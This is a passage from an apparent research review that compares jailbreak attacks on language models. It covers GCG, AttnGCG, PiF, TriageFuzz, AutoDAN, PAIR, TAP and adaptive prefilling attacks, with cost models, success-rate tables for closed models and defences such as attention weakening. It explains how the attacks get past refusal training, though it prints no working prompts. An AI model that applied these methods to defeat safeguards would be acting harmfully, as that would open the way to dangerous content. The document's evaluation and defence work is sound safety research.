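Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the vector that attention adds at the last formatting token in one layer, and $\mathbf{y}_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and everything else contributes (0, 1), for a total of (4, 2). The suffix's score is (4 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.9, and the score of everything else is 0.1. Unlike an attention weight, the score reflects what each token contributes as well as how much attention it gets.

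GCG suffixes had dominance scores about 1.5 times those of other suffixes, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma-2, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The trend held even among attempts the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of a successful attack.

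A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained. The dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes, but not what that contribution does. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how hijacking relates to the directions earlier researchers found in activations. Hijacking may be how a suffix weakens the refusal signal, in which case attention and the refusal direction would be two ways to measure the same process.

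### Adding attention to the search

Wang and colleagues turned their observation into an attack called AttnGCG, which rewards a suffix for attracting attention. They define the suffix's attention score as

$$s = \frac{1}{|A|\,|O|}\sum_{j \in A}\sum_{i \in O} W_{i,j}$$

where $A$ is the set of suffix tokens, $O$ is the set of tokens in the affirmative opening, and $W_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from opening token $i$ to suffix token $j$ in the last layer. Suppose the suffix and the opening have two tokens each. If the first opening token gives the suffix tokens weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.4, the score is the average of the four weights, 0.25.

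The search then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = w_t\,\mathcal{L}_t - w_a\,s$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the usual GCG loss, and $w_t$ and $w_a$ set the balance between the two terms. The usual loss is still necessary because a model that pays too little attention to the request may answer a different one. AutoDAN's prompts left the request with less than a third of the attention that AttnGCG's suffixes did, yet they succeeded on only 35% of requests on Llama-2 7B, compared with 58% for AttnGCG.

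The attention term raised average attack success from 64.3% to 70.6% across seven open models, tested on 100 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. Success rose on every model, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Some of this gain may be due to tuning. Wang and colleagues tried six weightings of the two terms on Gemma 7B. Success ranged from 64% to 75%, compared with 63% for plain GCG, and the main results use the 75% figure for that model.

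The gain was larger for universal suffixes. When Wang and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, average success rose from 80.3% to 91.7%. This fits the link Ben-Tov and colleagues found between dominance and universality. However, they found no such correlation in the final layers, and AttnGCG measures attention in the last layer.

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed their own version, which rewards attention from the formatting tokens to the suffix across most layers. They optimised each suffix for a single request and measured how widely it worked on the same model.

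| Open model | Average universality, GCG (%) | With attention term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 |

However, they got mostly similar gains by keeping GCG's objective and starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak. This starting point already gives the suffix strong dominance, so hijacking may explain why it helps. But an attacker can get the benefit without measuring attention.

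### Transfer to closed models

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested no closed models, but Wang and colleagues did, using suffixes prepared on Llama-2 7B and on Mixtral, a larger open model. The table gives success rates in per cent, again as judged by GPT-4.

| Closed model | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, AttnGCG | Mixtral, GCG | Mixtral, AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 40 | 40 | 11 | 16 |
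| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 74 | 78 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 82 | 83 | 43 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 99 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first six rows give the main comparison, which covers 12 pairs of surrogate and target models. Average success across these pairs was 42.7% with GCG and 45.5% with AttnGCG. AttnGCG did better in nine pairs and equally well in three, so the attention term probably helps a little on these models. The choice of surrogate mattered much more, as AttnGCG suffixes averaged 53.8% when prepared on Llama-2 and 37.2% on Mixtral.

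Eight of the 12 pairs have a version of GPT-3.5 as the target, and most of the gain comes from them. For GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the averages are

$$\text{GCG: } \frac{3+1+15+5}{4} = 6\%, \qquad \text{AttnGCG: } \frac{4+1+18+5}{4} = 7\%$$

With 100 requests per pair, the difference is four successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance.

Both attacks almost always failed on the three newer models in the last rows, with GCG succeeding four times and AttnGCG twice across 600 attempts. (The paper's main text gives averages on Gemini 1.5 Flash of 0.5% for GCG and 1% for AttnGCG, but the appendix results in the table average 0.5% for both.) Wang and colleagues call transfer to the latest models unsatisfactory, but say AttnGCG performs well on models released before 25 January 2024. Their claim about the older models is too generous, because the GPT-4 version they tested dates from November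 2023 and complied with at most 4% of requests.

Success on a closed model can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues measured a 15% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro with Llama-2 as the surrogate. Google updated the model's interface on 14 May 2024, and when the researchers repeated the test four days later, GPT-4 classified none of the attempts as successful.

High success on GPT-3.5 is also a poor guide to success on other closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), another optimisation-based attack with suffixes prepared on Vicuna, reached 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Adding the refusal term from IRIS to GCG produced a larger gain on GPT-4o, though that result used a different surrogate and the best of 50 suffixes.

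### Measuring the importance of words

Suffixes may transfer poorly because each one dominates only the model it was made for. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, investigated this without looking at attention weights. They had a model predict a word describing the intent of a prompt, then removed one token at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed, which they call the token's perceived importance.

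In a request for bomb-making instructions, the words "bomb" and "build" had 58% of the importance for Llama-2 7B's chat model. In the base model, importance was spread almost evenly over the request. A GCG suffix made on the 7B chat model took 63% of the importance there but only 35% on the 13B version, which refused. Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on the 7B model to 40%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix depends on the weights of the model it was made on and on the exact order of its tokens. This is a plausible explanation for poor transfer, but the figures come from a single example.

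Their own attack, Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF), replaces neutral words in the request with similar ones instead of adding a long suffix. It aims to spread importance more evenly, so that the harmful words stand out less. Its objective uses only the surrogate's output predictions, so PiF isn't a mechanism-guided attack.

PiF's default surrogate is BERT-Large, a 2018 model that predicts missing words and wasn't trained to refuse requests. In attacks on Llama-2 13B, it worked slightly better as the surrogate than Llama-2 7B's chat model, so PiF apparently doesn't need a surrogate that refuses.

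Lin and colleagues tested PiF on the 520 AdvBench requests and reported two measures of success for closed models.

| Closed model | Replies without a refusal phrase (%) | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.7 | 2.53 |
| o1-preview | 93.1 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.4 | 2.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 | 1.74 |

The first column relies on a list of refusal phrases, and the second on scores that GPT-3.5 gave the replies. A score of 1 means the model declined or changed the subject, and 2 means it gave a warning or general information with nothing openly objectionable. A score of 3 means the reply engages with the request but isn't glaringly inappropriate. A score of 4 means the reply contains clearly prohibited content, and 5 means the model did everything the user asked.

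On this scale, the average reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to harmless. The refusals don't explain the low average. If the 20.6% of replies that the phrase list counted as refusals all scored 1, the average $x$ for the rest satisfies

$$0.206 \times 1 + 0.794\,x = 1.74$$

which gives $x \approx 1.9$. The supposedly successful attacks therefore scored, on average, slightly below the level for a warning or general information. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 2.6. Some individual replies may have been much worse, but 97.7% and 79.4% are not the rates at which these models gave harmful help.

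When Lin and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 also judged it harmful, PiF's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6%. A published attack that rewrites requests as persuasive appeals had reached 60.0% by a similar measure, so PiF's advantage is small. PiF can also try several versions of a text on the target, so 63.6% is not the success rate of a single transferred text. On Llama-2 13B, PiF's success rate, measured with the phrase list, fell from 100% to 72.7% when it was allowed only one query.

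Each example attack in the appendix includes an affirmative opening as well as the replaced words. Lin and colleagues don't report how well the replacements work without that opening, so some of PiF's success may come from it.

### Attention as a defence

Attention patterns are more useful for explaining how suffixes work on open models than for making them transfer to closed ones. They also seem better suited to defence, because a company can monitor and change attention in its own model.

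Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that needs no retraining. It greatly weakens the highest-weighted 1% of attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens. For each of their three open models, they used 1,500 GCG prompts, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence. The defence reduced the success rate to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by about 2 points at most.

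Hu and colleagues' defence instead concentrates attention, so that each head takes most of its input from fewer tokens. The model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request if those tokens are in the request, but it may miss the request and give an irrelevant answer if they are in the attack text. On four open models, the defence performed about as well as one earlier method that alters the user's text and better than another.

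Both teams tested their defences on attack prompts prepared without the defence in place. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for text that spreads its influence over many weak attention links, and neither team's results show how well the defences would work against such text.

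## The case that internal signals make attacks cheaper

AttnGCG's attention term added about three percentage points to GCG's success on closed models, which hardly justifies the work of measuring attention. But an internal signal could also reduce the resources needed for an equally successful attack, so that more people could carry it out. Several papers since 2025 claim such savings. They don't all measure the same resource, and a large saving in one can leave the attacker no better off overall.

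### Computation, queries and skill

An attacker who prepares text on a surrogate pays for the computation there, for queries to the closed model, and for the skilled work of setting the attack up. The average cost per harmful request is

$$\frac{C + H}{n} + qp$$

where $C$ is the cost of computation, $H$ is the cost of human work, $n$ is the number of requests that share the same attack text, $q$ is the number of queries per request, and $p$ is the price of a query.

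In an invented example, computation costs $100, a specialist spends two hours at $50 an hour, and each request needs four queries at 5 cents each. An attack on a single request then costs $200.20. If the same text works for 1,000 requests, the average cost falls to 40 cents per request: 10 for computation, 10 for human work and 20 for queries. Halving the computation cost would save $50 on the single request but only 5 cents per request on the thousand. A faster search therefore saves little for someone who already has a universal suffix, and much more for someone who runs a new search for every request.

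The saving can also disappear. If the faster search relies on a probe that takes the specialist another hour to train, the attacker spends the $50 saved on computation on labour instead. The text may also transfer less well. At 40 cents per request and a 20% success rate, each success costs $2. If the faster search lowers the cost per request to 35 cents but also lowers the success rate to 10%, each success costs $3.50.

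Attackers also face limits on queries besides price. Providers limit how many requests an account can send and may suspend it after repeated failed jailbreaks. An attacker with plenty of computing power may still have only a few attempts at the closed model.

### Fewer queries to a closed model

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that attacks which repeatedly reword a request waste most of their queries changing words that have little to do with the refusal. Their attack, TriageFuzz, uses an open surrogate model's activations to estimate which words trigger refusal, and a second language model then concentrates its rewriting on those words. TriageFuzz isn't strictly a transfer attack, because the text keeps changing during the attack on the closed model, but the surrogate's estimates guide those changes.

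This can only work if models tend to refuse the same requests. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on each of several open models and compared how the probes ranked a set of prompts. The rank correlation between two models was often close to 0.9, but it was this high partly because the set mixed harmful and harmless prompts. With equal numbers of each, two models that separated the groups perfectly would have a correlation of 0.75 even if their rankings within each group were unrelated.

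The team tested closed models using HarmBench requests and three rival attacks that need no internal access. PAIR has one language model reword the request in response to the target's replies. Each success on the open model Vicuna takes about 34 seconds and costs under three cents, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). TAP extends PAIR with a branching search that drops unpromising versions, and GPTFuzz alters handwritten jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of requests for which an attack succeeded at least once within the stated number of queries.

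| Closed model | Queries allowed | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzz | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38.5 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 80.5 |

TriageFuzz succeeded more often than PAIR with the same number of queries and needed fewer queries to reach the same success rate. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, TriageFuzz reached a 68% success rate with 10 queries, while PAIR needed 20. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TriageFuzz succeeded more often with 10 queries than PAIR did with 25.

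The paper's best-known claim, that TriageFuzz reaches 90% success with over 70% fewer queries, is based on tests of open models. On Gemma 7B, for example, it needed 18 queries, while the best rival needed 62. The tests on commercial models stopped at 25 queries. By then, TriageFuzz had passed 90% only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no rival had passed 90% on any of the commercial models.

These results are good evidence that access to a surrogate can reduce the number of queries an attack needs on a closed model. It is harder to say how much of the reduction comes from the internal signal. TriageFuzz did worse when Chen and colleagues had it choose the words to change at random, but they ran this test only on three open models.

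The choice of rewriting model, which doesn't involve reading activations, made a large difference at 10 queries. Replacing Vicuna 13B, the old model used in the main experiments, with Gemma 3 12B raised average success on six open models from 63.8% to 82.5%. With 25 queries, both averages were above 90%, so the choice hardly mattered. Switching between three surrogates changed the 10-query average by less than a percentage point. That fits the idea that different models share a refusal signal, and it means an attacker doesn't need to search for the right surrogate.

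The absolute rates deserve some caution because a safety classifier judged every reply, and each request gave it up to 25 chances to be wrong. If it mistook 2% of harmless replies for harmful ones, and the mistakes were independent, it would record a false success for

$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 40\%$$

of requests. The actual error rate may be much lower. The same classifier judged the rival attacks, so this is more of a problem for the 84% and 80.5% figures than for TriageFuzz's lead.

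A defender can bring the number of queries an attack needs back up by screening prompts. When Llama Guard screened the prompts sent to the six open models, TriageFuzz's average success rate after 25 queries fell from 92% to 58%.

TriageFuzz needs more computation than competing methods because it has to run the surrogate model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the extra computation worthwhile, and it probably is for an attacker who risks losing an account.

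### Less computation on the surrogate

AutoDAN has to run each candidate prompt through the whole model to score it. Mechanistic AutoDAN, a version that Collu, Conte and colleagues present in *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026), runs only the earlier layers and uses a probe to predict from the activations whether the model will refuse. The highest-scoring candidates then go through the full model, and a judge assesses the replies.

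They tested it on 100 requests with each of three open models and no closed ones. The table shows the linear probe that gave the shortest total time on each model. The last column is the average time per request divided by the success rate, to include the time spent on failures.

| Open model | Scoring | Success (%) | Seconds per search round | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
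| Llama-3.2 3B | Full model | 100 | 0.69 | 43 | 43 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Probe | 99 | 0.33 | 49 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Full model | 87 | 0.80 | 139 | 160 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Probe | 93 | 0.32 | 86 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Full model | 89 | 17.44 | 868 | 975 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Probe | 82 | 4.79 | 754 | 920 |

The abstract reports the fall in time per round, which reached about 72% on the 27-billion-parameter model. The total time per request fell by only 13% on that model, and the time per success by 6%. With a slightly more complex probe at the same layer, the time per success was 975 seconds, the same as without a probe. On Llama, the probe made the attack slower.

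On the 27-billion-parameter model, plain AutoDAN averaged 19.6 rounds, and searching took about 342 of its 868 seconds. Writing and judging full replies presumably took most of the rest. The probe cut searching to about 112 seconds, but the attack then needed 23.3 rounds on average, and the time spent on everything else rose from about 526 to 642 seconds. That increase offset half of the time saved on searching.

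Total times also varied too much between requests for Collu and colleagues to find a consistent trend. They present the method as comparable to AutoDAN rather than faster.

Total time did fall by 38% on Qwen3Guard, but the probe's ability to predict refusal doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers reversed the score, so that the search favoured prompts the probe rated as likely to be refused, the attack still succeeded on 92% of requests, compared with 93% before. Success on Llama hardly changed either. On these two models, most of the success seems to come from replacing words with synonyms and trying again, and a meaningless score that was quick to compute might have saved as much time. Choosing candidates at random would have been a useful comparison.

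The reversed test did not include the 27-billion-parameter model, where the signal probably matters more. Attacks using a probe on that model's first layer succeeded on only 32% of requests, compared with 82% using a probe on an intermediate layer.

The same paper tested transfer only among the three open models. The next table compares success rates, in per cent, for prompts made with plain AutoDAN and prompts made with a linear probe on the same intermediate layer of each surrogate.

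| Surrogate | Target | AutoDAN | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 34 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama-3.2 3B | 61 | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Llama-3.2 3B | 66 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 27 | 50 |

The probe improved transfer from both Qwen surrogates but worsened transfer from Llama. An attacker who chose a Qwen surrogate would have got more successes for about the same computation, but could not have known this in advance. The judge was rather lenient, because it was given only the first 100 to 150 tokens of each reply and was instructed to count a reply as a success if it was heading towards harmful information.

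### Faster suffix searches

GCG can run for hours and still fail, so it leaves more room for speedup than AutoDAN. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) make the strongest claim in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*. Their method, Subspace Rerouting, searches for text that moves a model's activations out of the region associated with refusal. The search doesn't have to predict a reply, so each step can stop at the last layer it targets. They report success rates of 80% to 95% within minutes or even seconds.

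The method can target a probe, the refusal direction or an attention pattern. Winninger and colleagues found that targeting individual attention heads worked less well than targeting the overall activation, which fits the modest results of AttnGCG.

Winninger and colleagues tested four open models with between one and three billion parameters, and no closed model. Moving the activations also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Many of the suffixes got a model to talk about bombs and then write a Python class named "Bomb". The researchers attribute this to the probe's training data, which contained many requests about hacking and few of other kinds. They used a language model to judge the answers and checked doubtful cases by hand, rather than counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Still, finding a suffix for a tiny model in seconds doesn't show how hard it is to find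 one that works on a commercial system.

A more recent experiment shows how much the apparent reduction in search effort can depend on the judge. In July 2026, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (*Optimizing Against Safety Representations*) gave plain GCG and several versions guided by the refusal direction the same 200 search steps on Llama-2 7B, then tested the resulting universal suffixes on new requests. The table gives success rates in per cent according to three judges.

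| Attack | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaken the signal at one layer and position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Weaken the signal at all layers and positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Erase the direction inside the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Cakar and colleagues take the rise from 76% to 91% as evidence that an internal objective makes each search step more effective. But 39% of plain requests count as successful attacks under the phrase list, compared with none under the other two judges. The best suffix in the table worked on 4% of requests according to the HarmBench classifier. After 200 steps, the suffixes had mostly removed the refusal phrases without producing harmful help.

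Erasing the direction inside the model worked far better, so the signal was a reasonable target, but the short search had failed to find text with the same effect. A longer search might succeed, but it would reduce the saving. The team did not test this attack on any other model, open or closed.

The paper also reports a 33-fold speed-up, which came from a separate method, Soft-GCG, and not from the refusal direction. Soft-GCG treats each position in the suffix as a mixture of tokens during the search and settles on actual tokens at the end. It took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and its objective was still to make the model begin its reply with chosen text. The largest speed-up measured in the paper therefore came from a better search procedure with an output-level objective. But this didn't guarantee success on stronger models. In the Gemma 3 family, Soft-GCG's success rate,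 as measured by the phrase list, fell from 58% on the one-billion-parameter model to zero on the 12-billion-parameter one.

### Replacing human skill

Handwritten jailbreaks need little computation, but someone has to think of them, and they stop working. The handwritten template that Collu and colleagues started from succeeded alone on 34% of requests on Llama-3.2 3B, 4% on Qwen3Guard and none on Qwen3.6 27B. Automation can make up much of this shortfall. Plain AutoDAN started from the same template and reached at least 87% on all three models.

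Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks*, try to automate the writing as well. (They are not the team that developed AttnGCG.) Their attack, AGILE, first has a language model rewrite the harmful request to fit an innocent-looking conversation. It then uses attention weights and two classifiers trained on activations to guide small changes to the wording.

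AGILE's transfer tests used prompts prepared on Llama-3 8B against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper counts all four as closed, although DeepSeek-V3's weights are public. On Claude, ActorBreaker did better than AGILE. AGILE beat every rival on two of the other three models, and all but ReNeLLM on the third. Neither ActorBreaker nor ReNeLLM uses internal signals.

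The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged these rival methods, which can adapt to the model they are attacking but here too had to use prompts prepared on Llama-3 8B. It is a fair test of transfer, but it doesn't reliably show how much effort each method would take for an attacker who can query the closed model.

AGILE takes more computing time than AutoDAN or Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns. A full run over HarmBench's 200 requests took AGILE 93,468 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 27,125 for AutoDAN and 15,198 for Crescendo. A lighter version of AGILE that leaves out the invented conversation took 30,182 seconds and worked about as well.

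Wang and colleagues describe the lighter version as nearly twice as fast as AutoDAN, but they count only its editing stage, which took 17,064 seconds. They leave out the time spent rewriting the requests and training the classifiers. Someone testing many open models could spread the rewriting time across them by reusing the rewritten requests, but an attacker with one surrogate and one closed target needs the full time.

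AGILE also needs several attempts. It makes 25 versions of each request and counts a success if any of them works. On Llama-3 8B, where this gave a success rate of 76%, the team's breakdown by type of request gives the rate for a single version:

$$\frac{1557 \times 22.22\% + 3443 \times 9.56\%}{5000} \approx 13.5\%$$

Of the 5,000 versions, 1,557 ask for specific instructions and the other 3,443 are vaguer. If the attacks on closed models used the same 25 versions, AGILE would need about as many queries as the largest budget in the TriageFuzz experiments allowed.

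Most of AGILE's success comes from the rewriting, which needs no internal signals. When Wang and colleagues added the stages one at a time, the rewriting gave by far the largest gain and the guided edits gave a smaller one. Using attention to choose which words to edit, instead of choosing them at random, raised average success across six open models from 72.9% to 75.8%. They did not make this comparison on the closed models.

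Reading internal signals takes its own skills. Someone has to choose a layer and assemble suitable training data for the probe, and the bomb-themed Python classes show what can happen when the data are too narrow. Collu and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a layer, because many layers with almost the same accuracy differed in how well they worked in an attack. A team that publishes working code does most of this work once for all later users, so the human effort may eventually be the smallest of the three. The same is true of published attacks that don't use a model's internals.

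## The case that attackers on closed models do not need internals

Most studies of mechanism-guided attacks compare each attack with the same search run without the internal signal. But an attacker on a closed model can also write jailbreak prompts by hand, have a second language model reword a refused request, send the same request many times, or spread it over a conversation. These methods require only sending text to the model and reading its replies. If they succeed as often on the same closed models with similar effort, knowing how an open model refuses adds little to what an attacker can do.

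Attackers on closed models may not need internals, because the target's replies are direct evidence of what it does, including the effect of any filters and standing instructions around it. Activations from an open surrogate model give information about the surrogate, and the attacker has to guess whether it applies to the target.

### Learning from the target's replies

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, the standard example of a text-only attack. PAIR's attacker model rewords the request in response to the target's replies, and could make up to 90 queries per request. The table shows PAIR's results on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, against closed models from 2023 and early 2024.

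| Closed model | Success (%) | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 48 | 23.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – |

The last column leaves out the queries that PAIR spent on requests where it failed. If each of those used all 90, the number of queries per success on GPT-4 was

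$$\frac{0.48 \times 23.7 + 0.52 \times 90}{0.48} \approx 121$$

That is several times the figure in the table, but still cheap at a few cents or less per query. Chao and colleagues contrast PAIR with GCG, which by their count uses about 256,000 queries per request. This comparison is less useful for closed models, because GCG's queries go to a model on the attacker's own computer, where no provider sees them.

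The reported success rates may be too low. When the judge, Llama Guard, was checked against human labels on 100 replies, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies. It evidently doesn't mistake plain refusals for compliance, since it flagged none of up to 9,000 replies from Claude 2.1. If it wrongly flagged 7% of refusals, almost every request would produce a false alarm within the 90 tries the experiment allows.

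Handwritten prompts did much worse in the same test. Ten of the most popular ones from a public collection succeeded, on average, for 20% of requests on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and none on either Claude model. Most of the gap came from adapting the text to the request and the target model.

PAIR's prompts also transfer. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% on each for GCG suffixes that worked on Vicuna. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5 (57% against 52%). An attacker can therefore prepare prompts on an open model without looking inside it, and get better transfer to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro than with GCG.

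### Near-complete success on the models of 2024

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reported much higher success rates than PAIR's. They wrote a prompt template by hand. When the template alone wasn't enough, they combined it with whatever else the provider's interface allowed. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

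| Closed model | Template alone (%) | Best attack (%) | What the best attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 96 | A search using token probabilities |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | A search using token probabilities |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | – | 100 | A suffix prepared on GPT-4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 100 | Control of the reply's first words |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 100 | Control of the reply's first words |

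An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the reply the maximum score of 10. The researchers also read the replies themselves and found many false positives for only one older model, Claude 2.1. They acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't always mean the answer would be useful to an attacker.

The success rate on these models left almost no room for an internal signal to improve it. Such a signal could only have made the attack more efficient or reduced the access it required. Either would have been useful, because most of these attacks need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which the search used to measure progress towards an affirmative opening. Anthropic's interface let the user write the beginning of the model's reply. Providers can withdraw such features,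 and OpenAI had already disabled two earlier attacks by changing a related one.

The search can also be long. Each run had up to 10,000 steps, and every step on a closed model requires querying the target. Starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request shortened the search considerably.

The attack on Claude 3 Sonnet is closer to a text-only one. Andriushchenko and colleagues prepared a prompt suffix on GPT-4, also a closed model, then sent the full prompt to Claude models and sampled several replies. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests on Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none on Claude 3 Opus. Preparing the suffix required token probabilities but no access to any model's weights. The handwritten template's success rate varied just as much between models. The standard version worked on every request on GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none on GPT-4o. The 72% in the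 table comes from a version rewritten for GPT-4o. Success with these attacks depends on a skilled person adapting them to each target.

### Using only a surrogate's output

An attacker can also use an open model without reading its activations. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had a language model write readable prompts and scored each one by GCG's loss on the open surrogate model. A second model explained why some prompts scored better than others, and a third used that explanation to revise the instructions for the next round.

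They then sent the closed models either only the most promising prompt for each request or every prompt that the search had produced, about 240 per request at the default settings. The table compares both approaches with PAIR and its extension TAP, which use no surrogate. Each range covers the results from the different surrogates.

| Closed model | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | One transferred prompt (%) | All transferred prompts (%) |
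|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 88 | 28–42 | 78–94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 | 50 | 12–18 | 54–66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 28 | 2–4 | 10–36 |
| o1-preview | 16 | 20 | 10–14 | 6–56 |

These success rates are more trustworthy than most because the team checked every apparent jailbreak by hand, but they cover only 50 HarmBench requests. Oddly, with Llama-2 as the surrogate, sending all the prompts to o1-preview succeeded less often (6%) than sending just one of them (10%). The gap is only two requests, so random variation in the replies could explain it.

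On GPT-4o, TAP did about as well as the transferred prompts without using any surrogate model. On o1-preview, averaging the loss over three surrogates raised success to 56%, compared with 20% for TAP. So preparation on open models can help against a harder target even when the attacker looks only at output probabilities. Sabbaghi and colleagues did not test whether a refusal direction would have guided the search better.

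### Transferred and text-only attacks on the same targets

Differences in requests, judges and query limits make it hard to compare success rates from separate papers. CASCADE, by Luo and Han, largely removes the first two differences by running all its attacks on the same 100 requests with the same judge. The next table shows the strongest attacks from each family, plus DAN as an example of a persona prompt. "One run" means each version of the attack gets one try, so a run can take from one to 80 queries. "All queries" counts a success if any query within the family's limit worked.

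| Family and query limit | Attack | Queries per run | GPT-4o, one run (%) | GPT-4o, all queries (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, one run (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, all queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred, 15 | GCG | 5 | 12.7 | 15 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Transferred, 15 | AmpleGCG | 5 | 13.0 | 16 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Transferred, 15 | DSN | 5 | 11.0 | 13 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Transferred, 15 | Adaptive | 1 | 4.5 | 9 | 11.9 | 44 |
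| Answer-style template, 5 | Refusal suppression | 1 | 28.0 | 38 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Persona template, 5 | DAN | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Disguise template, 36 | SequentialBreak | 3 | 81.8 | 98 | 15.7 | 60 |
| Disguise template, 36 | CodeAttack | 3 | 76.5 | 97 | 10.9 | 24 |
| Rewriting by a model, 80 | ReNeLLM | 20 | 55.8 | 87 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Rewriting by a model, 80 | TAP | 80 | 36.0 | 36 | 17.0 | 17 |
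| Plain request, 80 | None | 1 | 4.6 | 11 | 3.5 | 9 |

On GPT-4o, the best text-only attack succeeded about six times as often in runs of three queries as any transferred attack did in runs of five, so the difference in query limits can't explain its advantage.

The results on Claude Sonnet 4 appear closer, but only because of the attack labelled Adaptive. This is a fixed template and suffix published by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose search used only output probabilities. Luo and Han nevertheless group it with the attacks that need an open model's internals. None of the other transferred attacks did better on Claude Sonnet 4 than sending the plain request the same number of times, which succeeded on 5% of requests.

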